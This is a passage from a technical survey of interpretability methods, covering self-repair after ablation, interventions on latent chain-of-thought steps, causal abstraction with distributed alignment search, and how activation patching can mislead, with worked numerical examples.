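The smallest model repaired all of the damage and the largest repaired about a third. In the small model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression, but the large model has little suppression to weaken. The rise from 0.58 to 0.88 shows that backup heads still protected the answer at 12 billion parameters, although the direct contributions of all the remaining heads, apart from the suppression heads, rose by only 0.07 logits in total. Opposing changes in different heads may partly cancel out, but the study did not test this. Zeroing heads can itself disturb later layers, but Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend when they stored the heads' weights at lower precision instead of zeroing them, so zeroing alone probably doesn't explain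 it. All their prompts were IOI sentences built from templates.

The results on normalisation conflict less than they seem to. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. But Ahmad and colleagues swapped a neuron's value for the opposite one, which doesn't shorten the residual stream in the way that deleting a head does, and they recommend controlling for normalisation in deletion experiments. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of the increase in their effect, so most of the response they measured comes from something other than normalisation.

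Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies between tokens, and this variation remains unexplained. Uncontrolled doses might explain some of it. On IOI, mean ablation of head 9.6 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. However, the dose is defined only for a prompt with a matched partner, and most sentences in ordinary text have no obvious partner, so this explanation can't yet be tested on the data where self-repair looked most irregular.

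## How does a change at one reasoning step affect later steps?

In the experiments described so far, a change to an activation spreads through the model's later layers. When a model reasons in several steps, each step becomes input for the next, so the change can also spread through every later step. Much of this research uses small models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, because each step is then a single activation that researchers can overwrite.

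### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Models usually reason by writing a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary text. The model converts its final hidden state into a token, then takes that token as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces *Coconut*, a method that skips this conversion and feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input vector. Each of these vectors is a *latent step*. After a fixed number of latent steps, a special token switches the model back to writing text.

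Coconut training starts with full written solutions and replaces their steps in stages. At stage k, latent vectors replace the first k steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. A latent vector only has to help with that prediction, so it doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained one model as both teacher and student. The model writes out its reasoning before answering when it acts as the teacher, and runs six latent steps before answering when it acts as the student. A loss term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". A small MLP also transforms each latent vector before the model reads it. With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of the arithmetic word problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning and 19.1% for answering directly.

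Neither method specifies what the model should compute at the third latent step or the fifth, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Overwriting one step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, overwrote latent steps one at a time. They treat each step as a function of the question x and the steps before it:

h_t = f_t(h₁, …, h_{t−1}, x)

An intervention on step 3 lets the model compute h₁ and h₂ as usual, then replaces h₃, the vector for that step, with zeros. The model then computes h₄, h₅ and h₆ from the altered sequence and gives its answer. The measured effect therefore includes everything the change does to later steps. The effect is reported as a flip rate, here the share of problems whose final answer changes.

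Researchers tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B, all with six latent steps, on 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Zeroing one step often changed 10% to 20% of the answers or more on GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA. The share of changed answers depended on which step was zeroed, and in several cases it peaked in the middle of the sequence. It was generally higher for Coconut models than for CODI models, and lower for the stronger underlying models.

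Li and colleagues infer that arithmetic relies more on latent steps than commonsense questions do. The flip rate may exaggerate the difference, because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem can be any number, whereas a CommonsenseQA question has only five options. The GPT-2 models also get more than half of the GSM8K problems wrong, and if their wrong answers are less stable than their right ones, this alone would raise the flip rate on GSM8K. Reporting flips separately for the problems that a model originally got right would help to settle whether the difference is exaggerated.

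### Stopping early or removing every step

*Early-stop decoding* measures how soon the right answer becomes available. The researcher stops the latent reasoning after step k and makes the model answer. Li and colleagues report S(k), the share of problems that the model has answered correctly after step k or any earlier step. On CommonsenseQA, S(k) typically rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K, it often kept rising, up to the sixth step in several models.

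S(k) can never fall, because a problem still counts as solved if the model later switches from the right answer to a wrong one. Some of the rise could therefore come from answers that vary from step to step. For example, a model that made a new random guess among five options at every step would reach S(1) = 20% and S(6) = 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% without any reasoning. The curves also begin at one latent step, so they don't show which problems the model could solve without latent steps.

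Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, recorded how many reasoning steps, counting from zero, a model took to first give its final answer and to stop changing it. On two logical reasoning tests, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any latent steps to settle on their answer, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On arithmetic, the latent models needed some of their latent steps.

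In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the latent steps from models based on GPT-2 small. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ProsQA, with steps | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with steps | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
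| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The pause-token model is trained in the same stages as Coconut, but it takes fixed, learned tokens as input where Coconut takes its own hidden states. On GSM8K, Coconut's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points without its latent steps. The version with mixed training stages was more accurate without them, so a model can also depend on latent steps that make its answers worse.

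The ProsQA results weaken an earlier explanation of how Coconut works. In ProsQA, the model must find a path through a network of categories. Hao and colleagues had proposed that latent vectors carry out a breadth-first search, which follows several paths at once. Coconut's accuracy hardly changes without those vectors, so a search within them can't be necessary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead attribute the good results on logic tests to training. When they trained individual models to answer either directly or after latent steps, Coconut's latent mode did no better than its direct mode on either logic test.

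### Building an influence matrix

A flip rate shows that a change reached the answer, but not which later steps it affected. To study this, Li and colleagues overwrote step t, stopped the model at a later step s, and measured how much its predictions for the answer had changed.

They used *teacher forcing* to keep the runs comparable. If both runs wrote their own answers, they might produce different tokens, and from then on they would be continuing different texts. With teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the correct answer one token at a time and records what the model predicts at each position, whatever it would have written itself. The procedure for one pair of steps is:

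1. Run the latent steps normally up to step s, supply the correct answer, and store the predictions P.
2. Run them again with step t set to zero, let the model recompute the steps from t + 1 to s, and store the predictions P′ for the same answer.
3. Compute KL(P ‖ P′), the divergence of the altered predictions from the normal ones, at each answer token, and average over tokens and problems.

The result is the influence W(t, s). Six steps give 15 pairs in which t comes before s.

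For comparison, Li and colleagues trained models to reason in writing, divided the text into up to six steps, and represented each step by the hidden state at its last token. On GSM8K, adjacent steps accounted for at least 60% of the total influence in each of these models. If all 15 pairs had equal influence, the five adjacent pairs would account for 33%. So each written step appeared to mainly affect the next. In the latent models, influence was less concentrated on adjacent steps, and more of it reached steps 5 and 6. In Coconut, an early step often had its strongest influence on the last step. CODI had fewer of these long-range effects, and its results varied more between underlying models.

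The published graphs exaggerate the difference between written and latent reasoning. They omit any influence below a tenth of the largest value, then keep only the strongest outgoing edge from each step. If a step affects step 6 slightly more than it affects step 3, the graph shows only the effect on step 6. This method leaves at most five edges in each graph, so the small number of edges isn't evidence that influence follows only a few routes. But the percentages for adjacent steps come from the full matrix, so the difference isn't just a result of how the graphs are drawn.

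### Long-range influence without a shortcut

After a change at step t, the model recomputes the steps between t and s, so W(t, s) combines any direct effect of t on s with all the effects that pass through those steps. Li and colleagues nevertheless interpret the pattern as influence that often bypasses intermediate steps.

A change at one step can have its largest effect on a distant step even if each step depends only on the one before it. Suppose that each latent step is a single number, twice the previous one, and that the readout is the current number. Adding 1 to step 1 then adds 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to steps 2 to 6, so step 1 has its strongest influence on step 6. If each step halved the previous number instead, the strongest influence would be on step 2. The difference between latent and written reasoning might therefore reflect whether changes grow or fade along the chain. To test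 whether step 1 affects step 6 directly, researchers could change step 1 while holding steps 2 to 5 at their original values, as in path patching. In the doubling chain, step 6 would then stay the same.

A shortcut would not be surprising, since ordinary arithmetic often needs one. In one training problem, a company has 600 employees, of whom 30% get a promotion and 10% get a bonus, and the question is how many get neither. The written solution computes 180, then 60, and subtracts both from 600 to get 360. The second step doesn't use the 180, so the third must use it directly from the first.

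The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. A written step usually contains many tokens, so overwriting the hidden state at the last token leaves the other tokens available to later steps. A latent step is a single vector, and overwriting it removes all of the step's content.

### Transplanting latent steps between problems

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) intervened on whole sequences of latent steps in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing every latent vector changed 10.7% of the answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Keeping the first vector therefore prevented less than a fifth of the changes, although the paper describes the early vectors as critical.

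They then transplanted the latent sequence from one problem (the donor) into another. If the sequence contains a solution to the donor problem, the answer should move towards the donor's answer. Transplanting latent steps changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. The score for movement towards the donor's answer was 48.3% for latent steps and 30.0% for written reasoning.

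Chang and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that latent sequences transfer a reasoning plan better than text does. If the directional scores are shares of the changed answers, only 1.2% of latent transplants changed the answer to the donor's, compared with 28.5% of text transplants. If they are shares of all transplants, the latent score of 48.3% is about what we would expect if the donor's answer became more or less likely at random. Either way, 97.5% of answers stayed the same after a latent transplant, probably because the model could still work from the original question.

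Aswal and colleagues found a larger role for latent steps in their smaller models. They ran each model on a question with a different answer, then restored the activations from the original question at the latent positions. On arithmetic, restoring one position recovered little of the original prediction. In both Coconut and CODI, restoring all the latent positions together recovered more than restoring the question's tokens. The two studies used models of different sizes and patched in different places, so the results don't directly conflict.

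### Perturbing written steps

Researchers can run similar tests on written reasoning by editing the text. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in a step and then forced an immediate answer by adding "The final result is". They did this with the preceding steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps perturbed too. Let y* be the model's answer after its full reasoning, whether or not it is correct. The two effects are

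N = P(y* | intact context, intact step) − P(y* | intact context, perturbed step)

S = P(y* | perturbed context, intact step) − P(y* | perturbed context, perturbed step)

N measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier reasoning is sound. S measures whether the step can lead the model to y* when the earlier reasoning is unreliable. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average of their sizes:

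TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

Suppose that perturbing a step lowers the probability of y* from 0.90 to 0.88 in an intact context, but from 0.50 to 0.10 in a perturbed one. Then N is 0.02, S is 0.40 and the score is 0.21. Testing only the intact context would have missed most of this step's influence, because the earlier steps already supported the answer.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores *decorative*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of the low-scoring steps were self-checks, in which a model appears to verify its work but its answer hardly depends on the result.

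The test forces an answer before the model writes any later steps, so a low score does not rule out an effect on those steps. In the problem about the 600 employees, changing 180 to 181 might barely affect an answer forced at that point, but if the model continued from 181, it would reach the wrong total.

Removing steps from the finished reasoning provides a partial check. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning and asked for the answer again, accuracy stayed close to its original level, whereas removing high-scoring steps lowered it quickly. So the model could mostly do without the low-scoring steps once the reasoning was complete. But the model had read the removed steps before writing the remaining ones, which may therefore contain results that depended on the removed steps.

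### Do latent steps have different functions?

Li and colleagues conclude that latent steps behave more like "staged functionality", with different steps performing different functions, than like uniform extra depth. They ran models repeatedly on each of a set of yes-or-no questions, kept the questions that produced both answers, and measured the support for each answer at every latent step. Teacher-forced predictions favoured one answer from early on, while a probe on the latent vectors found support for both until a drop at the last step. They infer that the output favours one answer before the hidden state settles on it. However, a probe can detect information that later steps never use.

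Li and colleagues' main causal evidence is that flip rates differ between steps. Part of the effect may come from the zeros themselves, since a zero vector may be unlike any latent step the model produces. Zeros may also disturb Coconut more than CODI, which transforms each vector before reading it. Li and colleagues compared zeros with five alternatives in the CODI version of Llama3-1B: the average over all steps, the average for the given step, and noise added to either average or to the original vector. Flip rates varied similarly between steps under all six, although weaker changes gave lower rates. This makes it less likely that zeros alone created the pattern in that model. However, none of the six was a vector the model had produced on another problem, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions may be off-distribution.

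Flip rates could also differ between steps that all perform the same operation, such as refining a provisional answer. Later steps could repair the answer after damage to an early step, while damage to a late step would change little if the answer was already settled. Flip rates would then peak at the middle steps, as they did in several of Li and colleagues' models.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a step does nothing, because other steps or the question itself may supply the same information. Backup heads similarly compensate for an ablated name mover. Aswal and colleagues' arithmetic results fit this explanation, since restoring all latent positions had a large effect and restoring only one had a small effect. They also found that changing latent steps can affect answers that don't normally depend on them. On ProsQA, they identified the directions in each latent vector to which the loss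 was most sensitive. Removing those directions left accuracy intact, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did.

An intervention on a step can reliably change the answer without showing what that step computes. To investigate this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted latent vectors into vocabulary tokens and searched them for the numbers in a known correct solution. On arithmetic, they found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that a model answered correctly. Aswal and colleagues used a similar readout and found that the pause-token model was less accurate than CODI but contained correct intermediate results more often. In every model, latent steps matched the written steps in the same position much less closely later in the sequence. Intermediate results are therefore often present in the latent vectors, but not in an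 order that would let researchers assign one calculation to each step.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) corrupts one input at a time and then restores activations from the clean run. If restoring a latent step reverses the effect of corrupting one input but not another, the step carries information that depends on the first input. This narrows down what the step might compute, although many calculations could depend on the same input.

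## Can a part of an activation be matched to a variable in an algorithm?

Overwriting a latent step can reliably change a model's answer without revealing what the step computes. *Causal abstraction* instead starts with a guess about the computation. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and makes the same change in both the algorithm and the network. If the match is right, the network's new answer will be the same as the algorithm's.

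### Running an algorithm and a network side by side

An interchange intervention tests one such match. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab gives a version of the earlier example, in which a network adds three numbers, i, j and k, and may store the sum S = i + j in a hidden unit. The *base* input is (1, 3, 5), which sums to 9, and the *source* input is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. If the unit stores S, copying its activation from the source run into the base run must change the output to 14, which is S from the source (4 + 5 = 9) plus k from the base (5).

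Neither input has 14 as its own answer, so a network that simply switched from one answer to the other would fail the test. Other hypotheses about the unit predict other answers:

| What the unit contributes to the sum | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing | 9 |
| k | 10 |
| j | 11 |
| i | 12 |
| j + k | 12 |
| i + k | 13 |
| i + j | 14 |
| i + j + k | 15 |

A successful swap therefore supports a stronger claim than an ablation does. In every row except the first, an ablation would normally damage the answer, which shows that the unit matters. But the replacement value, zero or an average, need not represent any particular value of S, so the hypothesis doesn't predict the new answer. The swap does test a prediction, but one pair of inputs is not enough. The hypotheses i and j + k both predict 12 here, so another pair is needed to distinguish them.

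For a network N, an algorithm A, a base b and a source s, the general condition is

N(b, with a set to a(s)) = A(b, with V set to V(s))

where a is the activation and V is the variable matched to it. If the condition holds for every pair of inputs, for every variable and for combinations of variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers test a limited set of pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, builds this into its definition, which requires a match only on a given dataset of pairs.

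Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. IIA can be low even if the network never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs. For example, a network that adds j and k first would always give the right sum, but none of its units would pass the test for i + j.

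### A variable spread over several neurons

The adding example assumes that one unit stores the whole variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this assumption can fail. Their example is a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, which are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

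h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. The hypothesised algorithm stores p and q separately before combining them. An obvious guess is that h₁ stores p.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying p from the source in the algorithm gives 1 AND 1, which is true. Copying h₁ from the source in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "false" and the guess is wrong.

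The hidden units contain the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers p and q:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

If a researcher swaps y₁ and then rotates the result back, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

Swapping y₁ gives the right answer for all 16 combinations of base and source, so its IIA is 100%. But swapping h₁ gives the right answer for 15 of the 16, an IIA of 94%, even though h₁ mixes the two inputs. This score is high partly because a network that always answered "false" would get 75%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score that a wrong hypothesis would get.

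### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a location in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Draw a base and a source input, and use the algorithm to compute the counterfactual answer, which is 14 in the adding example.
3. Run the network on both inputs, and multiply the two activations at the chosen location by the same rotation matrix R.
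4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source. Undo the rotation and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the counterfactual answer a high probability. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss, and leave the network's own weights unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 over many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that were not part of the training.

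The swap in steps 3 and 4 amounts to

h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations and the columns of P are the k learned directions. The formula takes the difference between the two activations, keeps only the part that lies in the learned subspace, and adds it to the base.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With these two results as the variables, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, whereas the best match to groups of individual neurons reached 73%. For a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS stayed near 50%, which is chance on this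 task. These scores are from the training pairs, so they may be somewhat too high.

Their second experiment shows that even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what a subspace stores. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence followed from another when the two differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. They then searched inside it for a smaller subspace that stored only the identity of one word, and this search reached 97% to 98%. So the larger subspace apparently held the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation between them. The first test couldn't detect the difference because swapping both words also swaps their relation. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the same check reached only 51%, which suggests that this network had computed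 whether the objects matched.

### With a flexible enough mapping, almost any algorithm fits

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

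- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why the theorem holds. If an activation still identifies the whole input, a flexible map can recover the input and compute any variable from it. If each output has some activation that produces it, the map can also replace the current activation with one that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map itself can therefore carry out the algorithm, regardless of how the network computes its outputs.

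The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, as long as numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because the final matrix may be unable to make some outputs the most likely, but this seems to be rare in practice.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that can't do the task. They trained a reversible neural network as the map instead of a rotation. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps fitted the natural algorithm well in the first layer and badly in the third, as in the original DAS study. The nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. The nonlinear map also reached an IIA of more than 80% on a network with random weights.

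For indirect object identification, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one hidden variable records whether the sentence repeats its first or second name, and the algorithm answers with the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear map reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size while their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, while an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the beginning. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

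The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. For the algorithm that stores the first object, even the nonlinear map's accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small, since the network's activations seem to encode the object.

The problem can remain even when the map is restricted to rotations. Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to random networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there were many more random combinations of neurons to search. Current language models have wide layers too, so a random network of the same size is a useful comparison for any DAS result.

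### Linear maps, new inputs and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. In their view, an unrestricted map does show that a network implements an algorithm, in the minimal sense that researchers could use the algorithm to control the network. They add that such an implementation may explain very little.

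They give an example of a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. One unit checks whether the first pair matches. A second unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and no unit checks the second pair. The result of that check can be worked out from the other two units, so a change of variables can make the circuit look as though it checks both pairs and compares the results. But to set "the first pair matches" to true under that description, a researcher has to fix the first unit and also rewrite the second so that it responds only to the second pair.

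One way to exclude such cases is to allow only linear maps. Later layers can easily read information that lies along fixed directions, so a linear map is more likely to identify something the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a nonlinear representation. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, so a search limited to linear maps could miss real variables. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more plausible but could not justify this intuition formally. They recommend choosing the type of map case by case.

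The other reply is that a good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs. If a child succeeds at comparing pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair, we would expect the child to manage arrows too. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

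Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their main scores come from held-out sentences, so the nonlinear maps had not just memorised the training pairs. But IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. Holding out pairs at random was therefore too weak a test to reveal this failure.

A small example shows how an abstraction can match on every tested input and still be wrong. Suppose that a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the data. It copies x₁ to a hidden unit and then to the output, and it ignores x₂. A researcher proposes the chain

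x₂ → hidden unit → output

On the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), this chain predicts every output correctly, and it also predicts what happens when the researcher sets the hidden unit to 0 or 1. On the input (1, 0), it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

One response is to restrict the explanation to inputs where x₁ = x₂. Its predictions are then correct, but it is still wrong about the cause. Even on the input (1, 1), the output is 1 because of x₁. To find the error, a researcher has to suspect that x₁ and x₂ might differ, and needs inputs where they do. Language data contain many such correlations, and for some, nobody has an input that breaks them.

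### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

A linear map that generalises to new inputs can still exaggerate how much a subspace contributes. DAS copies only part of an activation from the source run, yet this often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this happens.

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the whole difference between the two activations, and let v be the part that DAS copies. The rest, Δ − v, is perpendicular to v. If w is the gradient of the output measure, then to first order a change in the activation has an effect equal to its dot product with w. The effects of the two parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole:

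wᵀv + wᵀ(Δ − v) = wᵀΔ

If the whole has an effect of 1.0 and the learned part has an effect of 1.5, the rest must have an effect of −0.5.

A two-dimensional example shows how the negative effect can arise. Suppose changing the input moves the activation by Δ = (1, 0), and the output responds to both coordinates, with w = (1, 1.73).

| What the researcher copies | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
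|---|---|---|
| the whole difference | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| the part along the direction (0.87, 0.50) | (0.75, 0.43) | 1.5 |
| the rest | (0.25, −0.43) | −0.5 |

The learned direction lies halfway between the direction in which the input moves the activation and the direction to which the output responds. Copying the part along it raises the second coordinate by 0.43, although changing the input doesn't change that coordinate. Copying the rest of the activation has a negative effect because it moves the second coordinate back. So the larger effect doesn't mean that the learned part has isolated a variable from something that was opposing it. Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about whether such effects are an illusion or reveal a dormant pathway.

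If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

In the example, θ is 60 degrees, so the formula gives 1.5. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the end of the network, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

### Changing only the training objective

The geometry sets the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range DAS ends up. Cross-entropy rewards making the counterfactual answer more probable until its probability is close to 1, so it favours directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared objectives in 14 models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting from the same initial directions each time. They intervened on the final residual stream vector at the last position. The next-token prediction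 depends only on that vector, so copying all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole input.

| Objective used to train DAS | Effect of the learned direction, where the whole vector = 1 |
|---|---|
| cross-entropy on the counterfactual answer | 1.64 to 3.00 (median for each model) |
| match the source run's full next-token distribution | 0.91 to 1.06 (median for each model) |
| match the effect of copying the whole vector | typically within 3% of 1 |

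With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the whole vector in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task.

Changing only the part of an activation found by DAS can have a larger effect than changing the whole vector. This would be a success if DAS had separated the variable from a second feature that pushes the answer the other way. In CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the noun itself could be such a feature, because the pairs for number agreement change the noun as well as its number, for instance from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number. The effect of the part found by DAS was still 1.20 to 2.14 times that of the whole vector, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 for the original pairs, so the change of noun doesn't explain the larger effect.

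Testing on new data doesn't remove the excess effect either. On indirect object identification with two names and unfamiliar sentence templates, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole vector in all 13 cases. A direction can push every pair too far in the same way, including pairs that weren't in its training data. Testing on held-out names can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its training data, but not whether its effect is too large.

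Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 locations inside six models of up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of them, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. The median excess at those locations was 0.14 times the total effect of replacing the input. Training DAS to match the total effect also produced too large an effect, because most single locations carry only part of the total. Training it to match the effect of copying the whole activation at the same location reduced most of the excess to near zero.

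That last result is partly due to the objective, since optimizing for a particular value usually produces an effect close to it. The result shows that researchers can choose the size of a learned effect through the objective, but not that the better-calibrated direction represents the right variable.

### What this means for IIA and for benchmarks

The excess affects how methods rank. On CausalGym, which scores methods by how far they shift the output, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. CausalGym also reports a *selectivity* score, which subtracts what a method achieves on a control task with arbitrary labels. On selectivity, DAS was no better than copying the whole activation on the typical task, except in the two smallest of nine models.

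Some published results in which copying one direction recovers more than copying the whole activation may be noise. An earlier study reported that a single direction for sentiment in a Pythia model recovered 109.8% of the logit difference, at a site where copying the whole activation recovers exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

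IIA only counts whether the answer is right, so it often doesn't show how far an intervention has shifted the output. Two directions can both have an IIA of 100% even if one shifts the logit difference three times as far as the other. But when copying the whole vector leaves some answers wrong, shifting the output further can raise IIA. In about half of the cases where DAS had too large an effect at the final vector, its IIA was also significantly higher than the whole vector's. Sutter and colleagues likewise found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy, and suggested that the maps may have learned part of the task.

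Whether copying the whole activation is the right standard for IIA depends on the task. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, the counterfactual answer is the source input's own answer, so a perfect intervention would make the model behave as if it had received the source. In the adding example, the algorithm requires 14, but copying the whole activation gives 15. A method that isolates the sum i + j should score higher there than copying the whole activation, and a higher score would be evidence that the method had separated one variable from the others.

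*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks of this kind in its benchmark of methods for locating causal variables. Some of the pairs come from RAVEL, a dataset in which an intervention must change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's language, without changing its other attributes. Copying the full vector changes them all, so it fails completely on these pairs. The benchmark mostly scores methods by how often the patched output matches the counterfactual answer. For indirect object identification, it instead uses the squared distance between the network's logits and those the algorithm predicts, so an intervention that pushes the output too far scores worse.

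## Can an intervention give the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use?

A patch can give the expected answer through a computation that the model doesn't otherwise carry out. It can create an activation that the model never produces on real inputs, and neurons that are normally inactive may respond to it. When a patch produces the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts, researchers usually conclude that the model uses the patched part of the activation as the algorithm describes. That conclusion assumes that later layers process the patched activation as they would a natural one.

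### A three-neuron example

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a small network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The neuron h₁ is *disconnected*, because it holds x but has an output weight of zero. The neuron h₂ is *dormant*, because it is zero for every input but would change the output if something activated it.

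Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Their hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ is (2, 2, 0), and a patch along that direction adds it to the base activation.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
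| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For any pair of inputs, patching the mixture has the same effect as patching h₃. Patching the mixture works because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ can affect the output, although neither neuron does both. No natural input sets h₂ to 2. IIA would be 100% for both the mixture and h₃, so it can't distinguish them.

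### The same pattern in GPT-2

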